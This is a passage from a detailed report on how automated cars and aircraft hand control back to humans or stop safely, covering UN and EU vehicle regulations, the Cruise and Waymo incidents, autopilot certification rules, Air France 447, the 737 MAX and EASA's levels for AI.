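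Under Regulation No. 157, the car would remain under control even if the driver took 21 seconds to take the wheel. It could begin its stopping manoeuvre after ten seconds and, braking from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared, be stationary after 19. The driver would then take the wheel of a stopped car. Stopping is acceptable on a hard shoulder but could be dangerous in a live lane. A longer wait would prevent some of these stops, but the car would drive for longer with nobody ready to help. The regulation lets manufacturers set a wait of more than ten seconds, but allows a shorter one only after a severe failure.

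Drivers who respond quickly but badly are a harder problem for the rule. A driver can look up and take the wheel in three seconds without noticing the motorcycle in the next lane. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to stabilise their steering, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 1.3 to 1.4 kilometres. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away. This suggests that a planned hand-off before an exit is safer than one for sudden roadworks, even if drivers take the wheel equally fast in both cases.

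*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022), a later meta-analysis, covered the speed and quality of takeovers in 51 experiments. Drivers performed worse when they had been doing something else, especially if it used the same abilities as driving. Reading, for example, occupies the eyes. There was weak evidence that drivers also performed worse when they had less time to take over. Giving them extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference in the forms tested so far, so a better dashboard display may not solve the problem.

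The regulation allows, but does not require, manufacturers to have the car correct the steering for a while after the takeover and gradually reduce this support as the driver gets used to the task. Emergency braking must stay on. The car must not switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling speed, since the driver might then be unsure what the car was still doing. The attentiveness check requires only that the driver look in the right direction.

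Ten seconds seems long enough for most awake drivers to take hold of the wheel, and the required stop covers many of those who don't. The experiments give much less reason to think that a driver who has been absorbed in something else will be driving normally by then. Participants in simulator studies know they can't be hurt, which may make them careless, but they also usually expect a request at some point, which may make them unusually ready. It therefore isn't obvious in which direction the results are wrong.

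### Regulation No. 171: the driver stays responsible

A manufacturer can avoid most of these requirements by selling a system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers these Level 2 "driver control assistance systems", which can steer, brake, accelerate and, in some cases, start manoeuvres by themselves. They assist the driver without taking over the driving task, so the driver remains responsible throughout and the car never has to hand responsibility back.

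A Level 2 system relies on the driver to override it, while a Level 3 system hands control back to the driver. This difference matters most when the system reaches its limits. A Level 3 system has to recognise every situation that requires a hand-off. UNECE accepts that a Level 2 system may fail to recognise some conditions, because the driver should always be in control. If the car misses a lane closure, for example, the driver should already have seen it.

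| | Regulation No. 157 (Level 3) | Regulation No. 171 (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Events, faults, or an unavailable driver | A driver who seems disengaged, or limits that the system detects |
| Signal | A transition demand, escalated within 4 seconds | Distinct warnings to a driver who seems disengaged |
| Receiver | A driver who may be doing something else | A driver who must already be watching |
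| Fallback | A stop in the safest place the car can reach | A complete stop if the driver ignores the warnings |
| Evidence | Documents, track tests and road tests | Documents, track tests, road tests and monitoring in use |

Both regulations provide for a stop and require the car to monitor the driver. Under Regulation No. 171, the car checks for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. UNECE acknowledges that drivers tend to trust a system more and supervise it less as it improves. It also acknowledges that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't currently assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

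The same limit affects the attentiveness check at Level 3, but there it matters only for the moment of takeover. At Level 2, it matters for the entire journey, because the driver might have to correct an error at any second, without a ten-second warning and possibly with no warning.

### Why carmakers drew back from Level 3

Few drivers have received a Level 3 transition demand, and for now their number is unlikely to grow much in Europe or the US. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both dropped their Level 3 systems from new versions of their main models in 2026. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own system in 2025.

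Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot at the end of 2021 and later offered it in California and Nevada. In the US, drivers had to resume control within ten seconds of a request, according to EVMagz. The Chinese outlet 快科技 reports in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that the system worked only at up to 64 km/h, in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, and on roads with detailed maps. Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the US. Mercedes later raised the German speed limit for the system to 95 km/h, but did not offer it in the S-Class presented in January 2026.

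The company has given several reasons. Its representatives told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and US regulation, under which certification proceeds state by state. Georges Massing of Mercedes told Dickmann (2026) in June that feedback on the system had been very positive but that customers wanted it to do more.

BMW launched its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a €6,000 option for the 7 Series. It worked at up to 60 km/h and, according to BMW Group, let drivers do tasks such as editing emails. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW left it out of the 2026 model, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. According to BMWBLOG, the company said that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable" and that it would return to higher levels of automation when it had a viable business model.

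Stellantis never put its Level 3 system on sale. Three people familiar with the programme told Reuters that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technological challenges and doubts about consumer interest. Stellantis itself cited only limited demand and said the technology was ready to use (Reuters, *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions*, 2025).

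None of the three companies blamed the hand-off rule in these accounts. S&P Global (2026) attributes the retreat to high cost, low usefulness, weak demand and slow regulatory progress. Countries must allow Level 3 driving in national law before anyone can use it, and only a few have, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. Manufacturers also accept liability while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas with Level 2 systems liability stays with the driver and approval is simpler.

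TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an outside analysis, comes closest to blaming the hand-off. It argues that BMW's explanation is incomplete and that the handover problem was "managed rather than solved", but it also cites the system's price and narrow domain as factors.

The fallback may have contributed indirectly by raising costs. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would mainly need to add fully redundant steering, braking and power to move from its new Level 2 system to Level 3. A Level 3 car needs this backup because it has to handle a failure while a driver who may have been reading gets ready to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to be ready already. This suggests that the duty to keep driving until someone takes over makes Level 3 more expensive, but the companies didn't say how much of the cost came from it.

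BMW and Mercedes now emphasise advanced Level 2 systems. BMW's lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and Mercedes's can handle city junctions and traffic lights. Cars with these systems can do more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, but they require more continuous attention from the driver. For these cars, Regulation No. 171 and its equivalents matter more than any rule on transition demands.

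Mercedes has given conflicting signals about whether it will return to Level 3. Massing told Dickmann in June that an improved Drive Pilot would arrive in the next few years, working at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. In November, 快科技 reported that its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. If the improved Drive Pilot appears, it will be a much harder test of the ten-second rule. The systems that Mercedes and BMW withdrew worked at no more than 95 km/h, at which a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres, and the driver has to rejoin much faster traffic.

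## Driverless cars that must reach a safe stop

A Level 3 car stops by itself only if its driver fails to take over. A driverless taxi may have an empty front seat, or a passenger who can't drive, so a safe stop is its main protection when it meets a situation it can't handle. Someone in a control room may help, but usually by advising the car rather than steering it.

### Two UN rules and an EU regulation

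The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) have very similar content but belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a design before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

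GTR 26 also suits countries such as the US, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. It doesn't bind carmakers until a country adopts it. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each party to the treaty is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text into national law. A party that can't do so must tell the forum why. China told a UN meeting in January that its national rules build on the draft and add detail.

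In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected Regulation No. 185 to take effect in "roughly one month", but parties can object until late January 2027. According to the United Nations notice, more than a fifth of them would have to object to block the regulation.

The EU already has its own law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles that work within a set area, along a fixed route or in a car park. The EU's small-series scheme limits carmakers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit for that use.

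### Features with and without a fallback user

The UN rules divide automated features into those that need a "fallback user", a person in the vehicle who must be ready to take over, and those that don't. One car could have both kinds, such as a motorway feature that needs the driver and a parking feature that works with nobody inside.

For features that need a fallback user, the draft of GTR 26 required the car to assess continuously whether that person was awake and correctly seated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supported this but asked for clearer definitions. It took "correctly seated" to mean not reclined and not too far from the controls. It also warned that the performance of driver-monitoring systems varies with lighting and that eyewear can interfere with them.

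Before the car gives up control, the user must also be "suitably engaged", which includes looking at the area relevant to driving. Draft guidance divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which summarises the UN working papers. Looking at one of these zones may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation.

The new rules seem to leave carmakers more freedom over the hand-off than Regulation No. 157 does, with its timed transition demand. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises. The car would have to:

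- combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and escalate the warning if the user didn't respond
- suspend films and similar activities on its own equipment when the hand-off began
- reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and increase it again if the vehicle became unsafe
- stop if the user wasn't suitably engaged when the time available ran out

Regulation No. 157 already requires the car to escalate its signals, suspend films, and stop if nobody responds. The proposers presented some of their changes as clarifications, so a careful manufacturer would probably include these functions anyway. But an approval authority can enforce an explicit requirement more easily than one it has to infer.

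EU Regulation 2022/1426 lets a vehicle with both manual and fully automated modes switch between them only when stationary. The driver therefore never has to take over a moving car in an emergency, but the car has to find somewhere to stop before every hand-off.

### Where may the car stop?

The UN rules call the end of a successful fallback a "mitigated risk condition". The EU regulation uses the older term "minimal risk condition", which it defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". To reach this condition, the car must signal its intention and slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres.

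According to the proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN regulation specifies when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The drafters expect the car to stop fully with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights, and they give stopping in the lane as one example.

Stopping in the lane may be fine on a quiet street but very dangerous just after a bend on a fast road. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) therefore distinguished a condition that is reasonable for the vehicle in its surroundings from the best condition a particular system can reach. On this view, a Level 4 car that can't reach a reasonable condition has failed, although it should still reduce the risk as far as it can. A car that can't leave a motorway lane couldn't pass just by stopping there as gently as possible.

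Reaching the edge of its operational design domain is one of the main reasons a driverless car must stop. The EU regulation requires the car to recognise conditions such as rain, fog, darkness and missing lane markings, and to anticipate leaving its domain. When it reaches the boundary, it must stop and warn any operator. Anticipation matters because a shuttle that detects worsening fog early can choose a lay-by, but if it waits until its sensors no longer work well enough, it may have to stop where it is.

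A trigger that is too strict causes needless stops. The 2026 amendment addresses one such case in car parks. If a brief positioning error makes a vehicle appear to have left its domain, the vehicle may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

For the UN rules, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that features with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location after leaving their domain. The drafting group had not fully explored how the two kinds might differ, and its experts recommended leaving out an explanation until the next phase of work. The UK has since listed further open questions, including what a car must do after stopping. The EU regulation covers part of this, allowing the car to move off again only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

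### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. In its recall report to NHTSA, it traced the problem to the collision-detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to do a technical review, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

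Moving to the kerb is usually sensible after a minor knock, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was the wrong choice here because the software had misunderstood what had happened. The car's first stop, in the lane, was much safer for the pedestrian than the attempt to pull over.

The EU regulation and the draft of GTR 26 differ on what a car should do after an accident. The EU regulation requires the car to aim to stop and to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should end in the safest possible place. A designer could read that as a reason to pull over, although the duty to protect human life would plainly rule out dragging someone. The draft of GTR 26 instead had the car "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. That would have ruled out the Cruise car's second movement, because the car had detected a collision.

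The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to this provision because emergency services take a long time to arrive in some parts of the US. A damaged car might then block a fast road for an hour after a harmless bump. A remote operator could check the cameras and release the car sooner. The EU regulation requires a camera view of the surroundings when remote operators are part of the safety design, but that view doesn't necessarily include the ground under the car.

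The crash may also reveal a gap in the UN rules, which require manufacturers to report certain failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026) argues that this duty doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way. If so, a crash as serious as Cruise's would still be reportable because of the injury, but a similar pull-over that narrowly missed someone might not be. In July 2026 the drafting group agreed to do more work on stopping places that contribute to a collision.

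Enforcing even a clear duty depends on the company fully reporting what happened. Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### Help from a distance

A UK paper for the UN drafting group distinguishes four kinds of remote support. In *remote driving*, a distant person drives the car. In *remote assistance*, a distant person supplies information while the car keeps driving itself, for example by confirming that a lane is closed. *Remote fleet management* means observing the vehicles without driving them, and *remote termination* means disabling an automated feature until someone lifts the block.

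Remote assistance is a form of deferral, because the car passes one decision to a person and keeps the rest of the task. That person needs a working connection, a good view and enough time to answer, but not fast reflexes.

The EU regulation allows a "remote intervention operator", when it is safe, to tell the car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, to change its route, or to confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator may ask the car to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator must never drive the car. The car must also log its requests to the operator and the operator's replies, with times accurate to within a second, so an investigator can measure how long the car waited for a reply.

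The UN drafting group listed remote assistance as future work, among items that the original versions of the rules didn't address. The UK has proposed agreeing on definitions first. There might then be requirements for what a car does when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive. The group that will do this work has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

### The San Francisco power cut

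That missing requirement had already mattered on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out of action across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. The company said a few days later that its cars sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

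Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. One car waiting for advice is a minor nuisance, but during a power cut hundreds of cars can meet the same problem within minutes. A designer who considers each car separately can miss this risk.

Suppose 20 remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send ten a minute and hardly wait. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait five minutes. The company could hire more staff for such days, but it could also clear the queue by letting the cars decide more of the easy cases.

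Waymo chose to change the cars, announcing an update that would give them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars would have handled most of these junctions correctly, most of their requests for help were unnecessary. By Chow's rule, the right threshold for requesting help also depends on the queue, because a five-minute wait in a junction makes deferral much more harmful. But a car with a lower threshold for proceeding will also cross some junctions where it needs help.

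Existing rules only partly address the risk that driverless cars will block traffic while they wait for remote help. The EU regulation requires tests to confirm that a vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by blocking the lane with too many emergency stops. When a vehicle depends on remote support, the manufacturer's scenarios must include failures of that support. An overloaded control room should count as such a failure, though the text doesn't mention it. The regulation's performance requirements set no maximum time for an operator to answer and no minimum number of staff per vehicle. The UN rules also forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic, but a test of a single car can't reveal a backlog of requests that forms only when a whole fleet needs help.

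### From fixed tests to a safety case

Regulation No. 157 sets numerical requirements for carmakers, such as the ten-second wait before a stop, and lists functions for an authority to verify. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the new UN rules rely more on three other forms of oversight than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE's *ADS* (2026)).

The manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. Once the vehicles are on the road, it must monitor them and report to the authorities.

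In a safety case, a developer might claim that a taxi can reach a safe stop if its main camera fails. The developer might argue that a second camera and the radar cover enough of the road for the remaining seconds of driving. The evidence might include simulations, track tests in which engineers disconnect the camera, and records from public roads. An assessor can then look for a weak point, such as a failure that disables both cameras.

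Regulators have good reason to want more than a track test. The EU regulation suggests that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation, an indicative figure based on accident data. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would complete about 5.5 million hours in a year. At the suggested limit, it would average about one death every two years, so a few weeks of testing couldn't distinguish a vehicle that met the limit from one that was several times worse.

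The EU regulation combines both methods. Manufacturers need an approved safety management system and must document their safety concept, but the authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. Testers may introduce faults or take the vehicle to the limits of its operating domain to see whether it stops properly.

For valet parking, the 2026 amendment goes further and lists specific failures for testers to create. They cover a sensor, cut its data connection, interrupt the wireless link to the car park, and disable a relevant system in the vehicle. A fixed list is easier to write for a car park, where vehicles may travel at no more than 30 km/h, than for a city taxi, but several of these tests would make sense for a taxi too.

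### How much testing is "sufficient"?

The UN rules require manufacturers to test the fallback response sufficiently, without specifying how many tests that means. In April 2026, during the drafting of the guidance, the European Commission submitted a revised explanation that relates "sufficient" to the scope of the tests. It encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they used. The revision omits the earlier text's references to user numbers and to statistical methods for judging sample sizes.

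This matters most for features with a fallback user, because the car's response to an unresponsive person depends on what people do. A manufacturer could test 100 road situations with the same three employees and learn very little about how a tired or inexperienced driver would respond.

The drafters kept some statistical guidance. Another revised passage, on tests with users, advises manufacturers to include people whose skills and behaviour reflect those of likely customers, not only engineers, and encourages them to provide calculations explaining the number of participants. An assessor could use that passage to question a very small trial of the fallback, but the guidance creates no new obligations, so it can't set a minimum number that the regulation lacks.

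The wording of the guidance may still change. The working group on automated vehicles sent a revised version to the UN forum in September, and it could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation is due to take effect about two months before then.

### Flexibility or self-attestation?

One argument for a flexible rule is that it has to cover many kinds of vehicle. A delivery robot on a fixed route and a taxi in a busy city need different tests, and a numerical limit that suits one may be useless for the other. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that manufacturers should be free to choose how they meet a safety objective, because the technology and the science of testing it are still developing. A fixed list of tests also encourages companies to prepare for those tests and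 neglect other dangers.

However, the same group complains that the validation rules set no clear benchmark for "sufficient" and could leave manufacturers with an endless duty to test. This weakens the case for leaving the word undefined, because the companies that want flexibility also want to know when they have tested enough. Requiring manufacturers to justify their sample size, without setting a universal minimum, might satisfy both demands.

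In comments to NHTSA on the draft of GTR 26, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) saw value in safety cases but objected to relying on them without independent review, warning that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts after they are on the road. If the US adopted safety cases without a reviewer, each company would decide for itself whether its evidence was good enough.

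The objection is weaker where an authority must approve the vehicle first, as under Regulation No. 185. The authority evaluates the safety case, audits the safety management system and may run its own tests. But the review depends on the reviewers' expertise, and the Alliance claims that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. The Alliance had an interest in saying so, because it was arguing against reviews before sale. If it is right, though, approval authorities may also accept arguments that they can't properly check.

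The text of Regulation No. 185 may make assessors' job harder. The UK has identified requirements in it that lack specific provisions for assessment. Japan has raised a related concern about cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. It can be difficult to trace why such a model failed, and therefore to show that a later version has fixed the problem.

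Consumer Reports wants the regulator or an independent expert to test the manufacturer's claims. It also wants reports to cover more than the number of crashes, including whether the car had left its domain, asked a person to intervene, begun a safe stop or used remote assistance. Companies would also have to disclose the miles driven, to show how often events such as emergency stops occur. The Alliance worries about duplicate reporting and about thresholds so broad that they would include injuries needing only a bandage.

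The US has not settled the matter. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving. The new guidance may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027.

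## Aircraft automation that returns control to pilots

Pilots were taking over from autopilots long before self-driving cars existed, and regulators expect trained pilots to be watching the instruments already. The rules therefore allow an airliner's autopilot to stop flying the aircraft as soon as it disengages, with the warning coming afterwards, whereas a Level 3 car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds to give its driver time to take over.

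### How an autopilot disengages

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the flight guidance systems of airliners and other large aircraft under 14 CFR 25.1329. These systems include the autopilot, which moves the flight controls, and the autothrust, which sets engine power. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the present rule for new designs and significant changes to existing ones. When it proposed the rule, the FAA cited four business-jet incidents, involving autopilot disconnection or improper pilot procedures, that "could just as easily have been accidents", according to FlightGlobal. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) consulted on revising its own standard, CS 25.1329, until February 2007. The European and US texts are now very similar.

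Either pilot can disengage the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel or, in many designs, by pushing hard enough against the controls. An autopilot can also disengage by itself, for example when it loses data it needs. The US rule doesn't list the situations in which an autopilot must do so, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to recognise every situation that calls for a hand-off.

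eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires that each pilot get a visual and auditory warning after the autopilot disengages, and that the warning be "timely and distinct from all other cockpit warnings". According to FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply, the sound should continue until a pilot presses the disengagement button, re-engages the autopilot or silences it in another acceptable way. Loss of autothrust requires only a caution, which is a lower level of alert.

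Section 25.1329 has no equivalent of the car's automatic stop for when neither pilot responds. Each pilot serves as the other's backup. Some small aircraft, however, now have Garmin's Autoland, which can land the aircraft if its pilot is incapacitated. The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020.

### Sudden movements and the edge of the envelope

A pilot who takes over also needs an aircraft that is still easy to control, so the rule limits the "transient", a disturbance in the controls or flight path that is not caused by the pilots' inputs or the weather. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause only a minor transient, which barely reduces safety margins and is easy for pilots to handle. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may cause a significant transient, which might injure passengers but must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength to correct.

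Pilots and autopilots trim an aircraft by adjusting its tail surfaces so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the controls. If the aircraft is badly out of trim, the autopilot may hide the problem by holding the controls against the imbalance, and the nose can pitch up or down when the autopilot disengages. The FAA circular, under the heading "Bark before Bite", calls for an alert before this happens. Ice creates a similar danger because it can gradually change how the wings behave while the autopilot compensates.

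Near the edge of the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft can fly safely, the rule requires protection from unsafe speeds, and a hand-off alone isn't enough. The system must have a means of avoiding speeds too far outside the normal range. If the aircraft goes outside that range anyway, the system must not steer it towards an unsafe speed. One of the circular's test cases is an engine failure at high altitude, where an autopilot that only held altitude could let the aircraft slow until it stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift.

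### How test pilots simulate surprise

Section 25.1329 assumes that after a malfunction the pilot will act "within a reasonable period of time", and the circular gives numbers for that period. Test pilots know that a failure is coming, so they have to wait before correcting it.

Engineers choose the most critical flight conditions for the failure, including weight, balance, speed and flap setting. They insert the failure and identify the point at which an ordinary pilot would recognise the need to act. The test pilot then waits for a set reaction time before starting the recovery. The pilot may overpower the autopilot or disengage it, and must restore a normal attitude without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force.

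For a "hardover", in which a control suddenly moves as far as it can, the time allowed for recognition should not normally be less than one second. Movement of the control wheel alone doesn't count as a recognition cue. The table adds that second to the reaction time for each phase of flight.

| Phase of flight | Reaction time after recognition | Earliest recovery after a hardover |
|---|---|---|
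| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Approach | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| End of the landing, for example below 80 feet | None | 1 second |

The delay is longest in cruise, when the pilots are likely to be least attentive. Gradual failures can take much longer to recognise. In cruise, testers may assume that the altitude alert will reveal a slow climb or descent, but according to the circular, a slow roll could go unnoticed for "a significant period of time" without a bank-angle alert.

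A few seconds matter because the aircraft moves away from its path faster and faster. Suppose a fault accelerates it downwards at 2 metres per second squared, and the pilot recovers with an upward acceleration of half that of gravity, about the most the circular allows when calculating height loss. The following figures are the aircraft's drop below its intended path.

| Recovery begins after | Drop before recovery | Further drop during recovery | Total |
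|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 m | 2 m | 6 m |
| 4 seconds | 16 m | 7 m | 23 m |
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 41 m | 141 m |

If a pilot takes twice as long to respond to an autopilot failure, the aircraft drops roughly four times as far. On an approach, a calculation like this determines the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot. The usual descent path falls one metre for every 19 metres forward, while the boundary that keeps the aircraft clear of obstacles falls one metre for every 29. The gap between them shrinks towards the runway, and the limit is the height at which the drop from a failure and a two-second delay would use up the whole gap. Aircraft with several independent autopilots can stay under automatic control at lower heights, because if one autopilot fails, the others can limit the effect.

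### Air France 447: a fast response that made things worse

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrust disengaged. The flight controls also switched to a mode with less protection against a stall.

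One of the pilots said he had the controls within about two seconds of the autopilot disengaging, which would have counted as quick in a certification test. But he pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, losing speed until it stalled. The faulty speed readings lasted only about a minute. At one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. The aircraft left its flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disengaged and hit the sea less than four minutes later.

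The trigger and the signal both worked: the computers detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable, stopped using them and warned the crew. The crew's takeover failed, and a test of reaction time would not have predicted that. The BEA found that the safety model relied on crews to control the flight path first and then diagnose the problem quickly, and that surprise could leave them unable to do either. The A330 predates the 2006 rule, but it isn't clear that the rule would have helped, because it also regulates the alert and the aircraft's movement more closely than the pilot's understanding.

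The closest parallel in the car research is drivers who take the wheel quickly but need much longer to steer normally. Airline pilots have far more training, but those who rarely fly by hand at high altitude may still have little practice at the task the autopilot returns to them.

### The 737 MAX: a pilot response that didn't come

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents began with false sensor readings, not with an autopilot disengaging. The readings went to MCAS, a function that worked only during manual flight and moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

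This was a missed hand-off because the software kept acting on data it should have rejected. The pilots were already holding the control column, but they had to work out that something else was moving the tail and cut its power with two switches. In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on them to counter the movement promptly.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in a September 2019 report. In simulator tests, Boeing had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not reproduced the faulty sensor or the other alerts it would set off. In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and other alerts indicated that speed and altitude readings disagreed. A crew interpreting all these alerts is in a very different position from a test pilot waiting for one known failure.

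A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The usual guidance assumed a response in about four seconds, which matches the one second for recognition and three for reaction in the table above, although MCAS was not part of the autopilot.

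The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control wheel, but the crew never cut its power. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power about 35 seconds after the first activation, but then couldn't move the stabiliser back by hand. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but still wrong.

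### What regulators changed

After the Air France 447 crash, regulators acted on both equipment and training. EASA ordered airlines to replace the type of speed probe involved. The FAA issued new icing requirements in 2014 that covered ice crystals. A 2013 FAA rule required US airline pilots to practise in a simulator for full stalls and for manual flight without reliable airspeed readings, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply. The rule also responded to other accidents, including a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York.

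For the 737 MAX, a November 2020 FAA directive required new software that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they differ too much, which is a form of abstention. MCAS can now activate only once each time the aircraft approaches a stall, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. The FAA also required new training. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA.

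These measures reduce the demands on pilots and prepare them better. The assumptions used in certification have been harder to change. The human factors group at GAMA, the trade association for makers of general aviation aircraft, reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents (GAMA, 2023). Its review covered 12 topics, including pilot response time, assumptions about crews and the choice of representative pilots, and the group made 15 recommendations of its own. The reaction times above come from the FAA circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), which the FAA still lists as active.

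A 2013 experiment suggests why the choice of test matters as much as the number of seconds. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on three emergencies: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the form familiar from training and as a surprise. The pilots responded well and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses to the surprises were less appropriate and varied widely.

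A study of eighteen pilots can't establish how slow the slowest pilots would be, and this one tested surprise in general, not only surprise at automation. But it does show a weakness in adding a fixed delay to a rehearsed response, because waiting three seconds makes a test pilot late without making the pilot confused.

### EASA's levels for machine learning

Aviation regulators now face systems that learn from data and whose behaviour is harder to predict from a written specification. The AI Act leaves most requirements for aviation to sector law, so EASA is writing its own rules. It classifies AI by how authority is divided between system and user. EASA (2026) describes the main levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, and the agency's 2024 concept paper divides them further.

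| Level | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1A | Augments the user's abilities | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the user choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
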